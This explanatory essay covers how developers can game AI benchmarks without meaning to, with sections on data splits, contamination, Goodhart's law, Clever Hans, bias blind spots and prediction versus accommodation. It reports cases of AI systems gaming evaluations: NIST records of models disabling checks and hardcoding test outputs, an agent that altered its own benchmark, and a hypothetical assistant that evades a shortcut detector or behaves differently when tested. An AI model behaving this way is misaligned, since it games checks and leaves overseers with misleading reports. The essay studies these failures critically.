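# Can AI developers notice their own benchmark gaming, and why do guards against shortcuts fail unseen?

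## What benchmark gaming is and how it can happen without intent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems or track progress. Benchmark gaming means raising the score without equally improving what the benchmark is meant to measure. Some developers do this on purpose. Others do it unknowingly, through a long series of choices that each seemed reasonable at the time. Unintentional gaming is hard to detect because nobody involved remembers doing anything wrong. It matters because developers use scores to decide what to build next and to tell the public what a system can do.

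### Training, scoring and revising

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, starts as a very large collection of random numbers, which training adjusts. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the numbers slightly towards a better prediction. Later stages show it worked examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or have it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever received a high grade (reinforcement learning). The developers then run the model on benchmarks, look at the scores, change something, such as the mix of training text, the grading or a training setting, and train and score again.

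The standard advice, as in the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, is to divide the data into three sets. Developers fit the model's parameters on the training set, compare variants of the model on a development set (also called a validation set), and use the test set only at the end, to produce the score they report. The development and test sets need to be separate because the best-scoring variant out of many usually owes its score partly to luck with the particular items it faced, and that luck does not carry over to new items. If a team tries ten values of a setting and keeps the one with the best test score, it has fitted that setting to the test, even though no test question entered the training data.

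A held-out test is one whose items and results played no part in building or choosing the system. A test can therefore stop being held out even if its questions stay the same. Once a team sees the score and revises the model in response, the test becomes a development test. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a way around this, in which analysts access the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits what they can learn from it.

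*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that benchmark owners often withhold the official test answers, so researchers report results on the development data. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, checks the model against that data after every pass through the training set and keeps the best version. Several well-known image models come with code that prints the word "test" next to scores on development data. An engineer who starts from such code can end up reporting a score on the same data used to choose the model, without intending to.

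*BAITBENCH* (2026) sorts the ways information about a test can reach a model into three types. Items from a common source can end up in both the training and test data. The training data can contain near-copies of test items, which a search for exact matches will miss. Or developers can repeatedly query the same held-out set and act on the answers. The first two are forms of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Repeated querying leaves nothing in the training data, so a team could search that data perfectly, find no contamination, and still have fitted its model to the test.

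### Shortcuts, guards and preparation

A shortcut is a method that scores well on a test but doesn't work on the task the test stands for. In *What does your benchmark actually measure*, the blogger shash42 gives multiple-choice tests as an example. Test writers often make up the wrong options, and the right one can then stand out so clearly that a model picks it without seeing the question. A guard is anything developers add to stop a shortcut, such as a filter, a penalty, a redesigned test or extra training.

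The words "to the same degree" matter in the definition of gaming because most preparation raises both the score and the ability. A borderline case is training on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of question a benchmark asks without using the benchmark's own items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named the practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They call it "not a malpractice" and think it is probably unavoidable. They compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When every model was given the same extra practice on the relevant kind of question, the newer models' lead disappeared, because the older models had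 mainly lacked practice with the format.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, got a similar result for mathematical reasoning. They compared a small mathematics model with a range of versions that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better, with reported gains averaging about 27 percent. Before testing, they trained every model on one solved example and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. This closed most of the gap between the original model and the fine-tuned versions. When they trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, scores on the two halves were nearly the same, which suggests that the procedure wasn't just fitting the models to the benchmark in a new way. Versions that had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model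 kept a lead, so some of the reported progress was real.

### Who does the gaming, and who knows

People use the word "gaming" for three situations that they would do better to keep apart.

Developers sometimes cheat on benchmarks knowingly. Meta released its language model Llama 4 in April 2025, and Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Whoever assigned the models knew that the published table concealed this.

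Developers can also game a benchmark without deciding to. The Edinburgh notes describe the case of Greg Park, who competed on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Kaggle shows a public ranking during the contest, computed on one test set, and uses another to settle the final order. Park understood the danger of fitting a model too closely to a test, but gradually did so anyway through small revisions. Park reached second place on the public ranking but finished below one of the simple reference methods that the organisers had supplied. Without the second test set, Park would have had no reason to doubt the high public score.

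Something like benchmark gaming can happen inside a company without anyone looking at the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Google and Meta chose the mix of pretraining text for Gemma and Llama 3 by trying variations and comparing the benchmark scores. Mixes with more text that resembles the test will tend to score higher, whatever the developers intended. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) repeats a suspicion that developers also pick training examples that closely resemble SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, but it presents this as an assumption in the field and offers no measurement. In all these cases the developers know what they did, but they may not know how much of the score came from it.

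Two studies found only small effects, though each could detect only some kinds of gaming. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 small models to compare choosing settings on development data with choosing them directly on the test. Choosing on the test inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by little, and the ranking of models barely changed when every model was treated the same way. This result covers one kind of choice, with 30 tries per run. It doesn't cover the choice of training data or competition in which some teams tune far more than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for gaming across the industry by estimating each model's general capability twice, once from benchmarks that laboratories had optimised for and once from the rest. The two estimates differed by not much more than random splits of the benchmarks would produce. This method can only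 detect gaming that favours one group of benchmarks over the other, so it would miss practice with a question format common to both.

The remaining case is a model that exploits the grading itself. Researchers call this reward hacking when it earns reward during training, but it also happens in evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, searched the centre's old test records and found models that looked up answers online, switched off the checks in a program, or wrote code that handled only the test inputs. In one set of hacking tasks, at least 4.8 percent of the records showed a "success" in which the model had crashed the target server instead of using the weakness it was supposed to find. The fuller NIST write-up sets aside what the model understood or intended and treats the evaluator's intent as what matters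 for measurement.

Developers can game a benchmark without meaning to if they report a score that their model got by exploiting the test. *The benchmarkpocalypse* (Luu, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. Luu left an AI agent running for a month to build a regex engine, which is software that searches text for patterns, and told it not to overfit to the benchmark. The agent's engine ran 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival. On a separate set of speed tests that had not been used in the work, it was ten times slower, and it failed to finish some of them in a reasonable time. Luu then spent a minute checking the original result and found that the agent had changed how the benchmark ran. With that corrected, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the rival on the original benchmark. Luu wrote the piece quickly and warns that the figures may contain further errors. A developer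 who gave the same instructions and trusted the first result would have announced a 40 percent improvement in good faith.

### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this family of problems is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in a 1975 work on monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in full in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* was about the auditing of British universities, with making it famous.

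*Embedded Agency* repeats David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four ways a measure can diverge from its goal. In the regressional form, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting by the measure partly selects for the difference between them, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In the extremal form, hard optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the correlation held. The causal form arises when the measure and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. These three forms can occur even when people are acting honestly, because only the adversarial form involves anything acting on the measure deliberately.

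Goodhart's law explains why a score can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure, even when no one intends to game it, but it doesn't give a general figure for how large the gap becomes. Mathematical versions of the law hold in some cases and fail in others, depending on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the gap between goal and measure. The law also doesn't address whether the person using the measure can tell that it no longer tracks the goal. A central banker who relies on a monetary indicator can also see prices and unemployment, and so will soon find out if the indicator stops working. A developer who judges a model's ability only by the benchmark has nothing to check it against, so a rising score looks like progress whether or not the model has improved.

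### A coding assistant and a silent detector

In a hypothetical example, a team is building a coding assistant. Users give it a programming problem and a few visible tests, each of which runs the code on one input and checks the output. The team wants the assistant to solve the problem, but finds that it sometimes writes code that only passes the visible tests. When a user asks for a program that finds the shortest route between two towns and provides three tests, the assistant writes code that checks which of the three test inputs it received and returns a stored answer.

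The team builds a detector, a second program that reads the assistant's code and flags this trick. It adds a penalty for every flag and trains until the detector falls silent. Then it announces that the problem is fixed, and everyone on the team believes it. Several states of affairs would produce that silence:

- The assistant now solves the problems, as the team believes.
- It still fits its code to the visible tests, in a form the detector does not recognise. The stored answers might have given way to a formula that happens to come out right on the three test inputs.
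- It has dropped the trick on the kinds of problem that came up in training and kept it for others, such as longer projects or another programming language.
- It drops the trick when something suggests a test and uses it otherwise. This would take evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested.
- It has moved to another shortcut outside the detector's scope, for instance switching off the checks or copying a published solution.
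- The training problems have become easy for it, so the trick no longer pays. Harder problems would bring it back.
- The detector has got worse. Engineers annoyed by false alarms made it less sensitive, and some true alarms went with the false ones.
- The trick has become rare enough to stay out of the sample that the team checked.

More than one of these can apply at once, and documented failures at AI laboratories resemble several of them. By training against the detector, the team has also turned a measure into a target, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

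*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents such a finding more carefully. The institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests, measured how many known cases the monitor missed, and published its cheating rates as lower bounds. It also said that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated undetected in the capability results it has reported. The institute was only testing these models, whereas the invented team trained its assistant against the detector, so the team has less reason to conclude that there was no cheating just because the detector found none.

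Three questions about the team are easily confused. One is whether the team can notice, which depends on whether it can get any evidence that distinguishes the first item on the list from the others. Fresh problems might provide that evidence, as might an afternoon spent reading the assistant's code. Outsiders usually have a harder time getting it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that for most models, developers publish no figures on how much test material the training data contained, and nobody without access to that data can measure it directly.

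The team may not notice. Luu needed a minute to find the altered benchmark, but nothing about the score suggested that a check was needed, and a team whose detector has just stopped raising alerts has every reason to move on to the next problem. Knowing about the danger did not protect Park either.

A team that notices it has gamed a benchmark still has to withdraw the announcement, accept a lower score, and perhaps delay the product. Whether it does so depends more on incentives and honesty than on knowledge. By LeCun's account, the Llama 4 team already knew about the gaming and published anyway.

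## Why people misjudge their own shortcuts

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited him free of charge in a Berlin courtyard, and by 1904 Hans was famous. He answered by tapping a forefoot. Asked for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine-tenths. He also gave calendar dates, picked out the wrong note in a chord, and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose experiments explained the horse's answers, recorded these details in *Clever Hans* (1911).

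Von Osten believed he had taught his horse, Hans, to think. He spent four years giving Hans something like a primary school course, using wooden pins, a counting frame and brass numerals, and rewarded right answers with bread and carrots. To teach addition, he hid some of the pins under a cloth, then lifted it and said "and". When Hans began to solve sums they had never practised, von Osten took this as proof that the horse understood what numbers mean. Carl Stumpf, the Berlin psychologist who questioned him about the method, regretted that he never tried a problem far too hard for a horse, such as the cube root of 729. If the questioner knew the answer, Hans would presumably have tapped nine times.

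Von Osten should have been worried that Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer. Visitors heard that this was because Hans, a sensitive animal, could tell when a person was ignorant and lost respect for them.

In September 1904 thirteen men met to investigate, including Stumpf, a circus manager named Paul Busch, and the director of the Berlin zoo. Some of the public suspected fraud by von Osten and by Schillings, a zoologist and explorer who had been sceptical until Hans answered questions that Schillings asked him. The group asked only whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. One member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, and others his hands. Busch, who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched the whole man and the spectators too. None of them saw any signals. Their report ruled out both tricks and "unintentional signs of the kind which are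 at present familiar". Stumpf later explained that Busch would have spotted any of the usual signals, intentional or not, and that he himself could not believe a horse would see movements that Busch missed. Many readers took the report to mean that Hans could think, though it never claimed this.

The commission had even tried roughly the right kind of test. In five trials, Schillings gave the horse a number while von Osten was indoors, and von Osten then came out and asked Hans to use it in a calculation. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. But in two trials Schillings had mistakenly told Hans to repeat the number, so the errors could be explained as obedience.

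Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the decisive experiments that October and November. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In the reading test, an experimenter held up a card with a numeral that only Hans could see in some trials and that the questioner could also see in others. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on Hans being tired or sulky.

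| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 trials |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

The figures of 89 and 6 percent that retellings often give come from a different experiment, in which Hans wore large blinders. He was right in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in only 2 of the 35 in which he couldn't. Pfungst had also tried smaller blinders, and in 39 of those 108 trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72 percent of the doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see, and by that count Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner. Because the smaller blinders only partly blocked the shortcut,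 they produced evidence that Hans wasn't using one.

Hans took his cue from the questioner's posture. People leaned forward a little to watch his hoof, and this started him tapping. They grew tense as he approached the number they were waiting for. When he reached it, they relaxed and their heads jerked slightly upwards, which made him stop. The jerk averaged about a millimetre in the people Pfungst later measured in the laboratory, and he estimated von Osten's at a fifth of a millimetre at most. If Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

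Pfungst had been giving these signals for some time before he discovered them. Afterwards he could produce them deliberately, and a questioner who managed to suppress them could make the horse fail. Suppressing them was hard, because Pfungst's head jerked involuntarily if he stopped thinking about his movements and concentrated on the number. In the book he reports that his movements are as pronounced as ever and just as hard to suppress.

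Two other people who knew about the cue largely stopped giving it, but they couldn't carry on normally without it. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand until he thought he saw the signal. His success rate fell from 73 percent to 20 percent with one student, and from at least 75 percent to 23 percent with Schillings. Pfungst thought the two men had become so afraid of spoiling the results that they could no longer concentrate.

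Stumpf judged von Osten honest, and capable people had looked hard for cheating, but the horse, Hans, could still have been reading cues that people gave without knowing it. Pfungst's comparison worked because it varied whether the questioner knew the answer. It would have shown that Hans could not calculate even if nobody had found the head movement that cued him.

Schillings had stopped believing that Hans could think before these experiments began, after some earlier trials in which nobody present knew the answer, and he accepted Stumpf's conclusion without hesitation. Von Osten got furious with Hans when the first blinder tests failed and briefly seemed to waver, but the next day he was as convinced as ever. When Stumpf told him the findings, von Osten forbade further experiments and went on exhibiting Hans. Visitors who had learned from Schillings exactly what movement to look for repeatedly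 reported that they saw none.

### The bias blind spot

Von Osten may have been unusually stubborn, but psychologists have since measured how ordinary people judge their own objectivity and found a milder version of the same problem.

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias on a scale from 1 to 9. On average, they gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might have grounds to think they are less biased than most people, so the next year 30 students compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85, and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases individually. A third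 survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport, found the same kind of gap.

The second survey also covered three faults that people can hardly miss in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish things sooner than one does). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could have been chance. So they didn't flatter themselves on every fault, and they admitted to ones that leave evidence, such as a missed deadline. Developers who game a benchmark unwittingly get no such evidence, at least at the time, because they see a better score.

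Lack of awareness and pride are hard to separate as causes of the blind spot, because the biases that people fail to notice also tend to be the embarrassing ones (a correlation of 0.49 across the 16 biases in the airport survey). Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the work with 969 participants and an analysis plan fixed in advance (*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, 2021). They found the blind spot again, but their participants also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than other people. Pride may therefore matter more than the original surveys suggested, although the gap between self and others was still larger for biases.

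Pronin (2007) gives lack of awareness a large role in why people miss their own biases. People who wonder whether they are biased tend to look inward for signs of it. Because bias mostly works outside awareness, they find none and conclude that they are being fair. Telling them about the bias doesn't reliably help. In a follow-up to the 2002 surveys, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how that tendency could have affected their ratings, but they insisted that the ratings were accurate.

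Intelligence does not seem to help either. In two studies reported in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, and if anything larger. A New Yorker article by Jonah Lehrer misreported this as showing that clever people are more biased. West and colleagues state that most biases weaken as ability rises, as a post on the forum LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out.

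West and colleagues found that people free of the bias blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. This counts against a possibility taken up in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), that people with large blind spots may really be less biased and are reporting this accurately. If the result holds, neither a developer's confidence in their own objectivity nor their modesty about it is good evidence of how biased they are.

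People can learn to correct for some biases. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had volunteers play a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback on several biases, including the blind spot. Their measured bias fell by more than 30 percent immediately and was still down by more than 20 percent two or three months later. But the game dealt with biases the researchers already understood, and it corrected players when they went wrong. Von Osten also got feedback every day for four years, but nearly all of it was favourable.

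### Choices made after seeing the data

A researcher can defend each of the many small decisions in a study and still be badly wrong about their combined effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. A researcher who studies effects that don't exist should therefore get a false positive about once in 20 attempts.

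Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated such a researcher with four ordinary freedoms. Choosing between two related outcome measures raised the false-positive rate to 9.5 percent. Adding ten people per group if the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7 percent. Being able to include gender in the analysis raised it to 11.7 percent, and being able to drop one of three conditions raised it to 12.6 percent. A researcher who used all four freedoms got a false positive 60.7 percent of the time.

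They made the same point with real students, some of whom listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" and some to another tune. According to the analysis, hearing the Beatles made students almost a year and a half younger in actual age, calculated from their dates of birth, and the difference was statistically significant. They got this result by adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, one of many facts they had collected, and by checking the results as they collected data, without deciding beforehand when to stop.

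In that demonstration they knew what they were doing, but they thought the same thing happens in ordinary research because the right choice is often unclear and the researcher wants a result. In a 2018 retrospective they recalled that they and many colleagues had dropped measures or conditions in this way. Everyone considered it about as serious as jaywalking, until the simulations suggested it was closer to bank robbery. They had known about the choices but had no idea how much difference the choices made.

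The 60.7 percent figure applies to someone who uses all four freedoms every time, so it isn't an estimate of how many published findings are false. Fiedler and Schwarz (2016), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, surveyed German psychologists and found such practices much less common than an earlier American survey had implied.

A researcher can also go wrong after running only one analysis. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) imagine a researcher testing whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a math problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. The expected effect appears among men, and the researcher can explain why. If it had appeared only among women, the researcher could have explained that too. The researcher ran only one test, but the 5 percent false-positive rate holds only if the researcher would have run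 the same test whatever the data looked like, and here a different sample would have led to a different test. Gelman and Loken came to dislike the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they suggest a conscious search through many comparisons. An honest researcher accused of this can truthfully deny it and still not see the problem.

Researchers do sometimes catch their own errors. Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012), in *Scientific Utopia II*, describe finding in a sample of 1,979 people that political moderates perceived shades of grey more accurately than people at either extreme. The result was significant (p = .01) and would have attracted attention. Before publishing, they ran the study again with 1,300 people, and the effect vanished. They found the error through new data, not by examining their consciences or their analysis, and would probably have published in good faith without it. Researchers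 can also remove their freedom to choose by registering the analysis in advance or carrying it out blind. Philosophers of science similarly worry that scientists unconsciously fudge a theory to fit results they already know.

### The same mistakes in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have at least as many choices to make, and they see a score after most of them. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) drew on their own experience to criticise the field's ad hoc design, poor data hygiene and weak statistics. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists more than forty practices that fall short of fraud but can make a published score misleading. It focuses on language models tested on public benchmarks.

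Some of these practices are hard to commit unknowingly. A team that tries its model on a dozen benchmarks and reports only the five on which it wins can hardly be unaware of the other seven, though it may persuade itself that those were poor tests. Contamination is easier to miss, because a program can collect a web page containing test questions along with billions of other pages, without anyone on the team seeing it. Developers may also train on text written by another model that learned from the test, and they could miss this even if they checked the origin of every file.

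Weak baselines are a borderline case. An engineer may spend weeks tuning a new method and an afternoon tuning the older one it is supposed to beat, and the comparison then partly measures the difference in effort. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned an established type of language model as carefully as its newer rivals and found that it outperformed them. The rivals' inventors presumably believed in their improvements. They knew how long they had spent on each model but had no reason to think this had affected the result.

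The random numbers used to start training create a similar problem, because two runs that differ only in those numbers can get different scores. A team could deliberately try many starting points and report the best result, but it could also rerun training whenever a score looks suspiciously low. Each rerun feels like fixing a fault, but if nobody reruns the suspiciously high results, the reported scores will drift upwards without anyone deciding to inflate them.

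The fullest evidence on how often researchers make such mistakes comes from scientists who use machine learning in other fields. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan study data leakage, in which a model is built using information it shouldn't have, which inflates its test score. For instance, a model that predicts high blood pressure will do very well if its inputs include prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. In May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had 41 papers from 30 fields, which together had found errors in 648 studies. Their 2023 journal article had counted 294 studies in 17 fields.

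The total is not an error rate, because the list includes only reviews that found something wrong, and a single review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 648. The share of papers with leakage varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers in one to all 17 satellite imaging papers in another. Many of the mistakes are basic, such as having no separate test data. Others are easier to miss, such as using the training and test data together to choose variables.

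Kapoor and Narayanan looked most closely at civil war prediction, where papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Four of the papers contained leakage. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled gaps in their data with estimates based on the training and test portions together, which let information pass between the two portions. Two later papers reused the filled-in data and inherited the error, so doing everything else correctly would not have prevented inflated scores. The fourth used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

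Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, according to the Princeton University page. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by going through the code. They want researchers to fill in a form arguing, point by point, that their model has no leakage, and they think this form would have exposed the problem in all four cases. Readers can check those arguments only if they can rerun the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan don't blame carelessness, and they doubt that any researcher is immune. Narayanan has had several such failures in his own applied work and expects to have more.

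## How much a passed test shows when the system was tuned to pass it

Suppose a team uses a sound test and avoids leakage, but adjusts its system repeatedly until it passes. Does that pass mean less than a pass at the first attempt? Philosophers have debated a version of this question since the 1840s, asking how strongly evidence supports a theory that scientists have adjusted to fit it.

### Prediction and accommodation

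A theory accommodates a result if someone built the theory to fit it, and predicts the result if it fits without having been built to. William Whewell held that a true theory must predict phenomena as well as account for them. John Stuart Mill replied that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not make much of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill and in 1921 called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis stronger.

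Most philosophers now accept that a theory can predict a result people already knew, because of cases like the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers knew about an oddity in the orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but many people count it as a prediction because Einstein doesn't seem to have used it in building the theory. The definition of a held-out test also depends on whether the data was used, so a public benchmark can still be held out for a team that has never let it influence the system. But someone who knows a result may unconsciously tailor a theory to it, so the philosopher Michael Gardner proposed counting only results that the theorist did not know. Similarly, a developer who has read the test questions can't easily establish that the questions had no influence on the system.

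A developer who has tuned a system to a test need not discard the score, because evidence used to build a theory can still support it. Ronald Giere took the most extreme opposing view, that such evidence gives no support at all because it never had a chance to refute the theory. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws a ticket many times, putting it back each time, finds that 30 percent of the draws are black, and proposes that about 30 percent of the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it comes entirely from them. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that Giere's view has an absurd consequence, since a theory with a long record of successful predictions would lose all its support as soon as someone modified it to fit one more fact.

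A more popular argument compares accommodation to shooting an arrow at a barn and then painting the bull's-eye around it. The philosopher Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, finds this intuitive but mistaken, because it confuses the theory with the theorist. The archer ran no risk of missing, and the scientist would likewise have built a different theory if the data had been different. But those different data would still have counted against this particular theory, whether or not anyone had built it to fit the actual data.

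Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters. Jarrett Leplin, for example, doubted that a theorist's hopes and intentions could affect a theory's standing. Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, also wants to keep contingent considerations out of judgments about how well evidence supports a theory. This view is comforting for a developer who has tuned a system, because it implies that an assessor should ask how many test items there were and how varied they were, regardless of what the team did beforehand.

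The reasoning works best for an assessor who can see everything relevant about the theory. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, object that real scientists never can. Most philosophers in the debate now hold a moderate position called weak predictivism, in which successful prediction has no special value in itself but is a sign of some other good quality, such as a reliable method. If an assessor could check for that quality directly, the history of whether the theory predicted the result or was fitted to it would add nothing. A physicist can read a rival's equations and form an opinion about how contrived they are, but a developer can work out only a little of what a model's billions of numbers do, so the history is more useful to the developer.

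Douglas and Magnus also imagine a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" what she has already found. Most people feel that she claims more support than she has. A developer who reports a score without realising how far the test shaped the system also claims too much support, but without intending to deceive. Dellsén finds one advantage in accommodation, since scientists who fit a theory to existing data are less likely to have faked the data to suit the theory. That may matter to outsiders who suspect fraud, but it doesn't help with unwitting gaming.

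### Fudging and overfitting

Lipton thinks Whewell was right, but for a less obvious reason. Scientists want a theory to be simple and to cover a wide range of evidence, and these aims conflict. If the data are already in, a scientist may "perhaps subconsciously" fudge the theory by adding complications to fit more of them. A scientist who doesn't yet know the result doesn't know which complications to add, and so will use the simplest theory available. Lipton compares this to a double-blind drug trial, in which the doctor judges more reliably because they don't know who got the drug. Pfungst's whispered sums worked on the same principle.

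Some fudged theories can be recognized without knowing their history. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, the theory's defenders proposed that phlogiston weighs less than nothing. The flaw in that proposal is clear without knowing when they thought of it. The history still matters because the person doing the fudging is a poor judge, and may find a patch natural when colleagues do not. Lipton separates the support a scientist believes a theory has from the support it really has. Knowing that the theory was made to fit the data is a warning that the two may differ.

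In AI development, a fudge would be a change that raises the score and nobody would have thought of without seeing the score. For example, the team with the coding assistant might notice that it loses points on problems about dates and add a few thousand similar practice problems. This could well make the assistant better. Lipton's argument implies only that the team's own opinion of the change is weak evidence, and that a good result on problems the team couldn't have anticipated deserves more weight.

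Lipton's simpler argument is that scientists can choose which predictions to check, and have a motive to choose ones that would impress others, whereas they have to take existing data as they find them. Similarly, a developer who commissions a new test can aim it at the areas where they doubt the system. This makes new tests better on average, but it gives no reason to discount a particular old test just because the developer tuned the system to pass it.

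Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the danger to overfitting. Observations contain errors, so a theory that fits them too closely partly fits the errors and will do worse on new observations. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, which means building a theory to fit data already in hand, is a bad method only when it lacks protection against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If an outsider knows neither the theories nor how the two women arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more, since it suggests that she did not overfit. If both propose the same theory, how each arrived at it makes no difference.

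Nor does it matter if the outsider can calculate the risk of overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately a family of curves will predict new data:

log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Each additional parameter lowers the score by one point, so it improves the score overall only if it raises the logarithm by more than one, which means making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Once both theories have a score, Penny's successful predictions add nothing further. Some accommodation is plainly harmless, as when a woman called Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

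This is fairly good news for a developer who has tuned to a test, provided that something kept the tuning from fitting accidental features of that test. But the formula can't show whether anything did. Douglas and Magnus note that its assumptions may not hold, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting in neural networks. A network can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects the puzzle this creates to the dispute over accommodation. So the developer is usually in the position of the outsider who can't inspect the theories and has to rely on whether they predicted anything.

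However, a system that predicts new answers correctly may still be using a shortcut, because the shortcut can rely on a real pattern in the test that isn't part of the task. If test writers make the right option stand out this year, they will probably do so again next year, and a system that relies on this will predict the new answers just as Penny predicted the rest of her data.

### Severity

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that whether a theory came before the data, or was built using the data, matters only so far as it affects the test's ability to find a fault. Mayo's minimum requirement, in *How My Book Begins* (2019), is that agreement with a claim is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to find it and had little or no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. *Severity* (Mayo, 2019) adds that data support a claim to the extent that the claim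 has survived a test highly capable of finding it wrong. A pass therefore supports a claim only if a fail would have been likely had the claim been false.

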